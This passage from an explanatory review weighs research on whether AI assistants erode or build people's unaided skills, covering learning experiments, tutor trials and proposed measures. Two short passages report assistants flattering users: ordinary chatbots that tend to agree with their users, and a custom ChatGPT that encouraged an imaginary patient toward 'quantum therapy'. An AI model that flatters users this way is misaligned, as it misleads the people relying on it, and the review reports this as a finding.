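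A second experiment repeated the first with changes to the design, and a third used reading comprehension questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college entrance test. The table gives results for the final three questions, which everyone answered without AI.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
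|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeated | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 17-point gap in the first row is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with GPT-5 could reach three by copying its answers. As a result, the group without AI lost 43 of its 163 members, while the AI group lost 6 of 191. The people who remained in the group without AI were therefore likely to be better at fractions on average. When the researchers repeated the experiment, they based exclusions on a short test given beforehand, and both groups lost similar shares. The gap shrank to 6 points, which was still statistically significant and is the better estimate.

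Part of the gap comes from people giving up. If we leave out skipped problems, people in the repeat experiment got about 79% right after using AI and about 83% right without it. Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people might persist less. After they watch an assistant finish problems in seconds, working at their own pace may feel unusually slow. They have also had less chance to discover what they can do by themselves.

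In the blog post *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, Glessmer suggests a simpler explanation, that participants may not have felt like trying. They earned about $3 however well they did, and the researchers had encouraged them to use the AI before taking it away. Glessmer says she would not have felt like doing fractions at that point either. This is a serious objection, because people who don't bother with three fraction problems for no extra money haven't necessarily become worse at fractions. The experiments can't settle the matter, since everyone took the final test immediately after losing the assistant. If the effect is mostly due to reduced effort, it might disappear after a break or when people have a reason to try.

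How people used the assistant seemed to matter. In the repeat, 61% of those with AI said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had mainly asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the 77% solved by people who never had AI. But people who had access to the AI and said they hadn't used it solved 89%. Leaving the AI unused can't have taught them fractions, so they were probably better or more motivated to begin with, and the same may be true of those who asked for hints.

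### Skills that people never learned

In the best-known trial in this area, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) divided nearly a thousand high school students into three groups for mathematics practice. One group used an interface much like ordinary ChatGPT, running on GPT-4. Another used a tutor based on the same model, with instructions designed to protect learning. The third had no AI. Students practised four topics in 90-minute sessions, with a test after each.

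During practice, grades were 48% higher with the ordinary chatbot than with no AI, and 127% higher with the tutor. On the tests, which students took without AI, those who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had never had it. The tutor's safeguards largely removed this harm, but its students did no better on the tests than students without AI. Their advantage lasted only while they had the tutor, as the effect of a nudge or a short-term boost would.

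The students did not recognize how the assistants had affected their learning. The Hechinger Report describes surveys in which those who had used the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those who had used the tutor thought they had done better on the test when they hadn't. Students may correctly feel that an assistant is helping with their exercises and still overestimate how well they will do on a later exam.

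Adults learning at work can have the same problem. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. None of them had used it before. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI, and those who had used the assistant averaged about 4 points less out of 27. (Shen and Tamkin give the difference as 17%, but it is closer to 15%.) Tamkin works at Anthropic, and Shen did the research as part of its fellowship programme. The result does not favour the company, which sells coding assistants.

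The assistant didn't save a statistically significant amount of time either, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing messages to it. The largest gap between the groups on the quiz was in finding and explaining errors in code. Programmers without the assistant ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them on their own, which Shen and Tamkin think is how they learned.

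Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the people with the assistant by how they had used it.

| What they did | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
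| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with a few questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had the AI check and fix their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The two people in the first row handed over as much of the writing as those who let the AI do everything, yet they scored more than twice as high. Two people are far too few to support a theory, and the more curious programmers may have asked more questions. Still, the pattern fits the idea that the harm comes from skipping the thinking rather than the typing. The people who kept asking the AI to fix their code were the slowest of all, which suggests that asking for a lot of help doesn't guarantee speed.

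These experiments last for hours at most. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same effect over years, in records from ALEKS, a commercial platform for practising mathematics. It compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require reading and manipulating an on-screen graph. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time spent on word problems relative to graph problems fell by 26.9% among college students and 31.3% among high school students, but did not fall among ten-year-olds.

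Rismanchian and colleagues looked for evidence of learning in a placement test that many American colleges use. On supervised tests, the odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems over the same eleven quarters. If 60% of students would otherwise have got a question right, that means about 53% did. The estimate is based on 6,698 answers, and the true fall could be anywhere from 2% to 44%. On unsupervised tests, the odds of answering a word problem correctly rose by 85%.

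Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI could explain why scores fell under supervision and rose without it. The rise does suggest that students used chatbots during unsupervised tests, but the fall could have a separate cause. For example, if students had become weaker readers after the pandemic, they would have done worse on supervised word problems, and chatbots would have hidden this on the unsupervised ones. The researchers also never observed AI use, and their records of study time and test results come from different groups of students. Four of the researchers work for the company that owns ALEKS.

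All of these results concern failure to learn rather than loss of existing skills. The programmers didn't already know Trio, and the school students were practising new topics. The ALEKS records compare students from different years, so they can't show that any one student got worse.

### Time spent reasoning alone

If the harm comes from missing practice, it should depend on how much thinking people do for themselves, not just on how often they ask for help. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* with 124 American graduates, who solved logic puzzles that involved putting six objects in order according to five rules. They worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes during which some of them could get help, and then alone again.

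Clicking the help button revealed the correct position of one randomly chosen object. Wu and colleagues called this AI assistance, but the helper was a simulation that was always right and gave no reasons. People earned a point for each puzzle they solved and lost either 0.1 or 0.18 points for each click, depending on their group. A third group had no help. Assigning the deduction at random let the researchers change how much help people used without telling them how much to use.

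| Group | Average requests | Gain in correct placements per minute | Time per puzzle at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | None | 1.95 | 92 seconds |
| Expensive help | 3.3 | 1.66 | 87 seconds |
| Cheap help | 6.7 | 1.32 | 112 seconds |

All three groups improved, as we would expect from people new to a puzzle. The group with cheap help improved least, although its difference from the group without help was not statistically significant by the usual standard. The clearest difference is in the last column. Once the help was gone, the group that had cheap help was as accurate as the others but took longer.

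Wu and colleagues then measured what share of the 20-minute phase each person had spent reasoning before asking for help. If two people each ask for help three times, the one who thinks for four minutes first has a higher share than the one who asks straight away. People with a higher share improved more. Each extra minute of reasoning alone was associated with about 1.5% better accuracy and 2.5% faster answers in the final phase. The number of requests was unrelated to improvement once the researchers controlled for initial ability.

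If thinking for longer helps people learn more, designers could let an assistant give plenty of help as long as people try first. But Wu and colleagues randomly assigned the price of help, not the time people spent thinking, so the association may arise because people who like puzzles both think for longer and learn more. The association is also weak enough that its true size could be close to zero.

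Other studies have similar findings and similar limits. An earlier study of logic puzzles by some of the same researchers, *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2026), found that heavy users of AI fell behind comparable people, while light users did about as well as those who didn't use it. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports two problem-solving studies in which people who kept thinking during conversations with an AI did better alone afterwards, but its design could not show that the thinking was the reason.

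### Skills that people already had

It is harder to show that an assistant has damaged an existing skill. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can now mark suspicious spots on the video as they work. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such software, looking only at procedures done without it.

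The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. These doctors already knew how to do the job, and missing an adenoma is more serious than getting a fraction wrong. But the study did not assign the software at random and had no control group of doctors who went without it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that the patients may have differed between the two periods, or that detection may have changed with the season or over time. Its search found no other direct evidence of clinicians losing skill after using AI.

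A much smaller study suggests the opposite effect in beginners. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, looked back at the work of six doctors and found that those who had trained with detection software did better on measures of quality in their later colonoscopies. The software may show trainees what to look for but make experts look less carefully. This is only a guess, since one study had six doctors and the other had 19.

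Most adults can also already judge, to some extent, whether a news story is true. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, followed 67 people through three sessions over four weeks. In each session, participants judged whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. They discussed the items with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which tried to persuade them of the right answer, and then judged some new items alone.

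With the chatbot, people's accuracy rose by about 21 percentage points. On the new items that followed, their accuracy fell from session to session, and by the fourth week it was 15.3 points lower than in the first session. Almost all of the fall came from mistaking fake items for real ones. Over the same period, people agreed with the chatbot more often. Rani and colleagues suggest that they had come to trust it to do the checking and had become less alert themselves.

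This doesn't look like the loss of a skill, because accuracy at the start of each session, before people had talked to the chatbot that day, fell by only 6.8 points over the four weeks, which was not statistically significant. If people had lost the ability to spot fakes, they should have done much worse then too. They may instead have been tired or inattentive after up to nine rounds of conversation about each of four items. The study also had no group that did the sessions without AI, so we can't tell how much accuracy would have fallen anyway because of boredom or harder items. The safer conclusion, stated in the study's full title, is that the conversations built no lasting skill.

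People's own accounts were again unreliable. Rani and colleagues classified 27% of participants as having started out sceptical but come to feel that the chatbot was teaching them to spot fakes.

### When nothing was lost

Some experiments have found no harm to unaided performance. Karny, Mayer and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with AI Assistance*, had 189 people play a fast computer game in which they steered a square to catch moving objects worth different numbers of points. A planning program could show them where to click next. People who always had its suggestions performed about 10% better than people who never did. People who had suggestions for only the first eight minutes did about as well in the last eight as people who had never had any.

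The program had neither taught them nor held them back. Karny and colleagues suggest that a game of quick perception involves little reasoning that players could hand over to the program. A player who follows a suggestion still has to watch the objects and click in time, and so gets most of the same practice. By contrast, a student who copies the answer to a fractions problem doesn't practice fractions. The comparison had only 48 people in each group, so it could have missed a small effect in either direction.

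*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) describes a randomised experiment closer to office work, in which people had to identify the root cause of a problem. When they later answered questions about it without AI, those who had used AI did no worse, and the less educated among them did modestly better. But because the questions were about the task they had just finished, they could draw on what the AI had helped them work out, so the result doesn't show how they would have handled a new problem.

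People who rely on an assistant can learn less than others without losing skill. In the 12-week chess trial, the students who could ask for the best move were still behind the other group weeks after training ended, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning*. But Glessmer notes that both groups had improved more than players who never used the training platform, so the extra help reduced the benefit of training without eliminating it.

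### How little this tells us about everyday advice

Most of these tasks resemble schoolwork. They have right answers, and people do many similar problems in a row, which makes learning easy to measure. But someone who asks an assistant about a mammogram or a job offer may not face another such decision for years, so the assistant takes away little practice. Relying on an assistant seems more likely to erode people's skill at judgements they make every week, such as whether a symptom needs a doctor, how to answer a difficult email from a colleague, or whether to believe something they have read.

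Hardly anyone has tested this. The UK AI Security Institute's trial of personal advice recorded whether people followed the advice and how they felt, but not how they handled their next problem alone. BIT gave people new decisions to make without the assistant and found no sign of harm, but participants had used the assistant for only a few minutes. The fact-checking study lasted longer and looked at an everyday activity, but it had no comparison group.

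A proper test would need some people to go without an assistant for months while others used one freely, which may be difficult to arrange. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the next pilot, the researchers warned people more explicitly, and about a quarter still used it.

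## Can a conversation with an assistant leave a person more competent?

The experiments on fractions and programming mostly tested assistants that would do the work for anyone who asked. Developers can also build assistants to teach, and some of these have made people better at doing a task without the assistant. The clearest successes had a specific method to learn, repeated practice, and usually a teacher or researcher who made sure that people practised, all of which an ordinary chat about a job offer lacks.

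### What a conversational boost needs

A reply can explain something well without teaching a skill. In BIT's experiment, people who had discussed sunk costs with the assistant were no better at the next sunk-cost problem. To work as a long-term boost, a conversation needs at least four things:

- A procedure the person can reuse. "This drug is worth taking" settles one case, while "ask for the risk with and without the drug" applies to many.
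- Practice with feedback. The person has to try the procedure on a case and find out whether they got it right.
- Help that fades. If the assistant always supplies the missing step, the person may never learn to supply it.
- The person's agreement. Learning takes attention, and someone who only wants a figure should be able to decline the lesson.

Elsweiler (2026), in *From Tool to Teacher*, finds similar elements in educational theory and applies them to search engines and chatbots. Fading comes from "scaffolding", temporary support that a teacher withdraws as the learner improves. Another approach lets learners choose how much guidance they get and when. Elsweiler also notes that people may ignore badly timed feedback, and that a system can't fade its help sensibly unless it can detect what the person already knows.

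Research on search engines gives mixed support. Elsweiler cites a study in which tips shown during a search improved people's knowledge of search features, and the improvement lasted at least a week. In another study, instructional support changed how people searched but not how much they learned.

### A sample exchange

Suppose someone writes to an assistant, "The doctor says a new tablet would cut my dad's risk of a stroke by 40%. That sounds huge. Should he take it?" (The figures in this example are invented.)

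The assistant replies that the user can't yet judge from the 40% figure how much the tablet would help. It then asks, "Shall I just list what to ask the doctor, or show you a quick way to check claims like this yourself?" The user chooses the quick way.

The assistant gives the procedure as two questions: out of 1,000 people like the father, how many will have a stroke in the next year without the tablet, and how many with it? If 10 would have one without it, a 40% cut leaves 6, so the tablet prevents 4 strokes. If 100 would, it prevents 40. The doctor can say which starting risk is closer to the father's.

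The user then practices on an example. The assistant describes a headline about a 20% increase in the risk of bowel cancer from eating a certain food, and asks what this means for 1,000 people who eat it. The user answers that 200 of them will get cancer. The assistant explains that the 20% is a share of the risk people already have, not a share of all the people. It adds, "Suppose 50 in 1,000 would get it anyway. What's a fifth of 50?" The user works out that there would be 10 more cases, for a total of 60.

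The assistant then tests the user on a new case without giving a hint. "A travel clinic says a vaccine cuts your risk of catching a disease by 90%. What else would you want to know?" The user replies, "How many travellers catch it without the vaccine." The assistant says this is right, mentions side effects and cost, and offers to help write down the two questions for the father's appointment.

This exchange contains a procedure, practice, feedback and consent, but only the beginning of fading. The user gave the right answer a minute after the lesson, with the rule still on the screen. In later conversations, the assistant could ask which figure is missing before supplying it, and eventually mention it only when the user overlooks it. The lesson has worked if the user asks the right question about an advert a month later, without the assistant.

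### Teaching a strategy that a computer found

The rule about absolute risk was already well known, but for many decisions nobody knows which simple strategy is best. In *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies*, Callaway, Jain and colleagues (2022) used AI to find the best strategy for a planning game and then to teach it.

Players moved a spider from the centre of a web to its edge in three steps, gaining or losing money at each. They couldn't see the amounts, but could pay $1 to reveal any one. The amounts ranged from −4 to 4 at the first step, −8 to 8 at the second and −48 to 48 at the third. Because the largest amounts come last, the best strategy is to check the end points first and head for a 48 as soon as one appears. The game resembles choices such as whether to start writing a paper or watch a video, where the larger rewards come later.

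To give feedback, the researchers calculated how good each possible action was. Let Q(b, c) be the amount a player who knows b can expect to earn, after paying for clicks, by doing c next and planning perfectly from then on. The cost of a poor choice is then:

loss(b, c) = max Q(b, c′) − Q(b, c)

The maximum covers every action c′ open to the player at that point, so the best action has a loss of zero. If the best click were worth 30 on average and the player chose one worth 22, the loss would be 8. A computer tutor made players wait longer after mistakes with a larger loss and highlighted what they should have clicked. So its feedback covered how players planned as well as which path they took.

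Everyone then played without feedback. In the scores below, 0 is what random choices would earn and 100 is the best possible result, or close to it. Each row comes from a separate experiment.

| Test | Trained with feedback on planning | Trained with feedback on the path taken | Practised without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same game, straight away | 94.4 | 73.5 | 77.0 |
| Harder game with five steps, straight away | 74.6 | 57.0 | 57.5 |
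| Harder game, 24 hours later | 81.2 | 49.0 | 57.6 |
| Planning a cheap road trip, straight away | 52.2 | 48.8 | 43.9 |

The third row shows that people kept what they had learned for at least a day and could use it on a harder problem. This is good evidence of a long-term boost, although a day is not very long.

The last row, for the road trip, is less encouraging. Players looked up hotel prices on the way to a city with an airport, and checking the airport cities first was again a good strategy. The tutor's students beat people who had practised without feedback by only about 8 points, and their lead over those who had received feedback on their paths was not statistically significant. Callaway and colleagues think even this overstates the benefit in real life, because both tasks were in one online session and people could guess they were related.

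In one further experiment, players improved only when they got both the waiting time and the highlighted answer. An assistant that politely explains a mistake provides only the information, though a conversation may make the mistake memorable in other ways. In another experiment, players kept using the strategy in a new game where it had little advantage. They hadn't learned when to use it, and Callaway and colleagues want this problem solved before anyone uses such tutors in the real world.

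*Discovering the curriculum with AI* (2024) reports a similar tutor for choosing between projects. People trained by it scored 0.35 standard deviations higher than people without a tutor. However, the two groups were equally good at switching projects when appropriate, so people had learned that part of the strategy without help.

In *Boosting human decision-making with AI-generated decision aids*, Becker, Skirzyński and colleagues (2022) avoided the problem of transfer by showing people step-by-step instructions while they decided. The instructions helped people plan a road trip and choose an affordable mortgage. They are a short-term boost, which may be enough for a mortgage, since most people choose one only a few times in their lives.

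None of these tutors held a conversation. They also relied on a mathematical model of the task to determine correctly what a person should look at next. An assistant has no such model for someone choosing between two job offers. It could still teach a general habit, such as working out which difference between the jobs matters most before comparing the details.

### Three trials of AI tutors

Tutoring systems built on language models hold conversations, and in 2026 researchers reported three randomised trials of them in ordinary courses. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial in Sierra Leone. Oreopoulos and Low tested Khanmigo, the AI tutor on the Khan Academy practice website, in Tennessee (*One Click Away*, 2026). Liu, Sweet and colleagues tested a study assistant at the University of Maryland (*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*).

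| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,763 in grades 7 and 8 | Below-grade-level students in 18 middle schools | 2,379 undergraduates |
| Length | Eight weeks | Two school years | One semester |
| How the AI helped | Mostly with guiding questions | With hints and questions, not answers | Mostly with direct answers |
| Use | 69% of students had at least 12 hours | The median student messaged it on a third of practice days | About 15% of students ever used it |
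| Effect (standard deviations) | +0.26 in maths | +0.06 to +0.08 a year in maths | −0.37 in final grades |

In Sierra Leone, teachers used Gemini in about half of their weekly maths lessons. They introduced the topic, had students work in pairs with Gemini and then led a class discussion. Guiding questions made up 76% of Gemini's messages and direct solutions 2%. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) reports that the share of students' queries aimed at building skills rose from 68% in the first week to 90% in the last.

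The gain would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. Google equates this with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries, which sounds like a lot partly because typical progress there is slow. The estimate is imprecise, and the true effect could be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.49. Google was testing its own product, but an outside organisation, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote and ran the tests. The final test came at the end of the trial, so we don't know how much students remembered months later.

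Students who were already good at maths gained the most. If we take Google's estimate at face value, a student one standard deviation below average gained only about 0.06, roughly what Oreopoulos and Low found among struggling students in Tennessee.

The Tennessee students practised on Khan Academy for about 30 minutes more each week than they otherwise would have, in remedial sessions they already had to attend. Their gains were similar to what other research would predict from the same practice without AI. This isn't surprising given how little they used Khanmigo. The median student messaged it in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake, and only 14.5% of all messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The trial is therefore better evidence for the benefits of practice than for those of AI tutoring.

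In the Maryland study, researchers randomly assigned which instructors offered the assistant. The fall of 0.37 comes from comparing sections of the same course. Across all courses, the estimated fall was 0.29, which was not statistically significant by the usual standard. Students in courses with the assistant also took part much less in online discussions, assignments and quizzes.

Students' use of the assistant can hardly have caused the whole fall of 0.29 standard deviations. If it had, the 15% of students who used it would have lost an average of about 1.9 standard deviations (0.29 ÷ 0.15), enough to take a student from the middle of the class nearly to the bottom. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, argues that the result is implausible for this reason. Perhaps offering the assistant changed how instructors taught, or the 15 instructors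 who had it happened to differ from the 15 who didn't. Palmer (2026), in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*, reports that the university is still holding off on a wider release.

### What separates the trials

The students differed in age, country and subject, so nobody can be certain why the results differed. One likely reason is how much students used the AI. In Sierra Leone, Gemini was part of the lesson and the teacher was in the room. In Tennessee, students had to practise but could ignore the tutor, and at Maryland they could ignore the assistant altogether.

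The studies also differed in what the AI did for students. The Maryland assistant had a tutoring mode, but only two instructors had it switched on at the end of the term. Students sought information, explanations or solutions in about 74% of their requests, while 11% involved practice or test preparation. Liu, Sweet and colleagues accept that their results don't show what effect a tutor that guides students would have. But withholding answers isn't enough to produce learning. In Bastani and colleagues' school trial, students who used the guarded tutor did no better on the test than students without AI.

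How much the AI helps also depends on what students would have without it. Oreopoulos and Low note that educational software tends to help most where it replaces especially weak teaching. Qualified teachers are scarce in Sierra Leone, whereas the Tennessee comparison group had small classes and often other practice software.

A trial that changes one feature at a time gives better evidence about design. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned more than 6,000 middle-school students to practise with or without AI help. It also varied whether they had to master a skill before moving on, and tested them a week later. The mastery rule by itself got more students to answer three questions in a row correctly but did not improve their test results. Combining the rule with AI help gave the most promising results, but the gains were only marginally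 significant and mainly on material the students had practised. The researchers conclude that AI helps when the exercise makes students work through their mistakes.

Other trials suggest that AI can teach. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) tested assistants that instructors had built for their own classes, including tutors that withheld final answers and quizzes that had students explain their reasoning. *StudentBench* (2026) found that AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains on material from the GRE, an entrance test for American graduate schools.

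*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) found that a single study session without AI raised test scores by 1.02 standard deviations. Access to AI increased that gain by about a quarter, but the extra gain then faded. Students with AI were also more likely to break the rules on the first test, which may have inflated their scores. Across 14 other experiments, the average benefit of AI was 0.19 standard deviations. So studying with AI doesn't usually cause the harm seen in the fractions experiments, but a gain measured straight after a lesson may not last.

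### Beliefs that last

A conversation can also change what someone believes. Zaino's *AI Financial Advisors and the Surprising Ways We Put Trust in AI* describes a study in which the economist Eric So and two MIT colleagues, Andrew Lo and Jillian Ross, built a chatbot to challenge people's misconceptions about money. They observed a significant and lasting shift away from those misconceptions, though Zaino gives no figures for its size or duration. An off-the-shelf chatbot did no better than a text box that asked people to reflect on why they held the belief. Eric So thinks this is partly because ordinary chatbots tend to agree with their users.

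Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found something similar in 2024 among people who believed a conspiracy theory. A chatbot based on GPT-4 Turbo responded to the evidence each person offered. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later.

Both results count as boosts under the reversibility criterion, because the effect remained after the conversation ended. But a person can keep a new belief without getting any better at judging the next claim. Someone might learn from a chatbot that last year's best fund probably won't be next year's, and still believe a salesperson who says a fund is safe because it is 30 years old. To test whether they have become more competent, we would have to show them misleading claims that the conversation didn't cover, mixed with some true ones.

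The conspiracy study came somewhat closer to this, because people also became less inclined to believe theories they hadn't discussed. That could reflect better reasoning, but people can become more sceptical of every such theory without getting better at telling true from false. In Rani and colleagues' study, conversations about news headlines built no lasting skill of that kind.

Whether a belief is true also doesn't affect how long it lasts. A chatbot that argues well for a false claim might change people's minds for just as long as one that argues well for a true claim.

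Some beliefs resemble skills because people can apply them to many decisions. "Choose the fund with the lower management fee" is one, but in Greubel and colleagues' experiment, following it would have led people who invested little to the wrong fund. A competent investor would also know to check the fee on each payment, which takes more than remembering the rule.

### Boosts for using an assistant

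People may also need skills for dealing with assistants themselves. Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues (2026) propose a set of boosts for this in *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift*. They use "entanglement" to describe how a person and an assistant adapt to each other over many conversations. They are concerned that this may lead to drift, a gradual and often unnoticed change in the person's beliefs, confidence or behavior.

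The person with two job offers might return to the assistant repeatedly over a month, asking first whether to join the start-up, then how to negotiate with it, and finally how to resign from their present job. Each answer may be accurate, yet the other offer has dropped out of the conversation and the person feels more certain without having learned anything new about the start-up. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues stress that drift isn't always harmful, since learning is also a gradual change, but the danger is that people don't notice it.

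Noticing depends on metacognition, which means monitoring and controlling one's own thinking. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues identify four moments when a simple routine could help.

| Moment | What to notice | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Before starting | A mistake would be costly or hard to undo | Decide what role the assistant should have, and consult an independent source |
| During a conversation | An answer feels unusually smooth or convincing | Ask for the strongest counterargument, or for the same content in a different style |
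| Over days or weeks | The same question keeps coming back in new words | Pause, or ask for alternatives and for ways the question might mislead |
| Before acting | Checking no longer seems necessary | Make an independent check, and wait if the stakes are high |

These are if-then rules, which tie an action to a cue so that people don't have to decide again each time. Remembering them is still hard, particularly for someone who feels sure of their answer and sees no need for one. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues therefore suggest self-nudging. Many assistants let users set custom instructions that apply to every conversation, and a user could write, "When I'm leaning toward an option, give me the best case against it before you help me carry it out."

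This instruction is a nudge that the user has chosen and understands, like the app that makes people wait before opening social media. But it might become less useful with time, because people could learn to skip the paragraph of objections. When the evidence overwhelmingly favors one side, a forced counterargument could also make a weak case look credible.

Custom instructions can also make matters worse. *Generative artificial intelligence–mediated confirmation bias in health information seeking* (Lopez‐Lopez, Abels and colleagues, 2025) compares ordinary ChatGPT with a custom version instructed to be friendlier and more engaging, using messages from an imaginary patient who distrusted conventional treatment and was drawn to "quantum therapy". The ordinary version pointed out the lack of scientific evidence, while the custom one encouraged the patient. This is one invented conversation,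 but it shows that a user could easily set up an assistant to agree with them.

Nobody has yet tested whether the four routines reduce drift. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues propose them as part of a research agenda and say future experiments should check whether the effects "wash out" with repeated use. Research on students gives some indirect support for teaching people how to use AI. *The impact of artificial intelligence on students' metacognition*, a systematic review, found that AI most clearly helped students plan and monitor their learning when teachers had trained them or given them prompts for the task.

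### People who don't want a lesson

One objection is that most people ask an assistant a question because they want the answer. The trials support this. Khanmigo was free and one click away, but students mostly didn't use it. "The issue is that most students don't use it that way," Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat, referring to its use as a good tutor. In BIT's experiment, the group whose assistant only asked questions had the highest dropout rate. Adults with jobs and children may have even less patience than students or paid volunteers.

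The objection is strongest against assistants that force a lesson on everyone. A boost requires consent, so a person who declines one loses nothing. In the sample exchange, the user could have had the list of questions for the doctor straight away. Elsweiler likewise favours letting people turn guidance on and off.

A lesson can also be part of the task. *AI as Extraherics* (Yatani, Sramek and Yang, 2024) proposes assistants that prompt people to think while they work. A writing assistant might correct small errors itself and ask the writer a question about the argument. This would take less time than a separate course, but the paper sets out a concept and doesn't test whether people learn more.

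Developers can also nudge people toward a boost. In January 2026, Khan Academy changed Khanmigo so that it opened by default soon after the page loaded, and later redesigned it to join in throughout practice. Defaults are good at getting people to start something, but learning also requires effort after that. Robinson, Gormley and colleagues (2026) found in *Access is Not Enough* that support from human tutors made pupils engage more with an AI reading platform, but Oreopoulos and Low report that the pupils' achievement did not rise.

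Teachers' involvement may make a difference. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes Goblins, an AI maths tutor used in Arizona, where teachers chose the problems and students could talk aloud to a cartoon version of their teacher. Half of the 6,000 students solved at least two problems a week, a far larger share than usually keeps up with such software. Those students also had higher test scores, but they may have been more motivated to begin with.

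Someone asking about their father's tablet has no teacher to assign practice. But unlike most students in a remedial maths session, they chose the question themselves and care about the answer. They might well spend two minutes learning to check a percentage, even if they would never take a statistics course.

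## How can designers tell whether a deployed assistant nudges or boosts?

Designers need to know how much an assistant helps people while they use it, what they can later do without it, and whether the wording of its replies changes their choices. The reversibility criterion covers only what happens after the assistant is removed, and it can be misleading even about that.

### Where the reversibility criterion fails

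Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff assume that a competence stays stable once someone has it, so behaviour that outlasts an intervention probably shows competence. With an assistant, behaviour can last for other reasons. A month later, the person who asked about their father's stroke tablet might still say, without the assistant's help, that a 40% cut in risk could mean very little. They may have learned to look for the starting risk, or they may only remember the answer about that tablet. They may also ask "out of how many?" from habit without knowing what to do with the reply. Or the conversation may have left them believing that all drug adverts exaggerate, which would mislead them about an honest one. Designers could distinguish these cases by testing the person on new claims, some exaggerated and some accurate.

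Behaviour that doesn't last is ambiguous too, because a return to the old level can hide erosion. For many users, nobody knows the old level, since they had used assistants for years before anyone tested them. Keeping everything else the same is also hard, because a user who loses one assistant can open another.

Competence doesn't always show in behaviour either. In the electricity trial by Paunov and colleagues, only students who started above the median in both knowledge of energy saving and environmental motivation saved electricity. A designer who claims that an assistant builds competence has to test that competence directly.

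### Two measures in place of one

In *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, Trattner (2026) proposes two measures that avoid most of these problems. They are meant for people who use AI to fact-check claims, but they would suit other tasks with right answers.

The Epistemic Transfer Effect (ETE) compares how well people do alone, some time later, after different kinds of practice. In simplified form:

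ETE(c, k) = E[Y_delay(c) − Y_delay(k)]

Here c is practice with the assistant and k is some other activity. Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and E is the average over people and problems. A person who has done both activities can't be tested as if they had done only one, so researchers randomly assign people to an activity and compare the groups' averages. Everyone must face new problems after the same delay and with the same other resources, such as web search. Trattner's full formula also specifies how closely the new problems resemble the old ones and which tests people take in between.

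Tool-Removal Cost (TRC) compares performance with and without the assistant soon after practice:

TRC(c) = E[Y_probe(c, tool available) − Y_probe(c, tool unavailable)]

The name "Tool-Removal Cost" is a little misleading, because the measure describes what the tool adds at the time. An assistant that correctly answers hard questions will have a large Tool-Removal Cost even among people who have lost no skill and don't feel dependent on it.

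Trattner recommends comparing the assistant with active practice on similar problems without AI, and with an unrelated activity that takes equally long. Developers might measure the benefit after one or two weeks, but a developer who claims that it lasts for months would have to wait that long to measure it.

### A worked example

Suppose a company has an assistant that helps people judge health claims in adverts and news stories. (All the figures here are invented.) The company randomly assigns volunteers to three groups. One practises on 20 claims with the assistant, another works through the same claims alone and then sees the answers, and the third does something unrelated. Straight afterwards, the assistant group judges new claims, each randomly assigned to be judged with or without the assistant available. Two weeks later, everyone judges another set of new claims alone.

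| Test | Correct |
|---|---|
| Straight after practice, with the assistant | 84% |
| Straight after practice, without the assistant | 62% |
| Two weeks later, after practice with the assistant | 61% |
| Two weeks later, after active practice | 68% |
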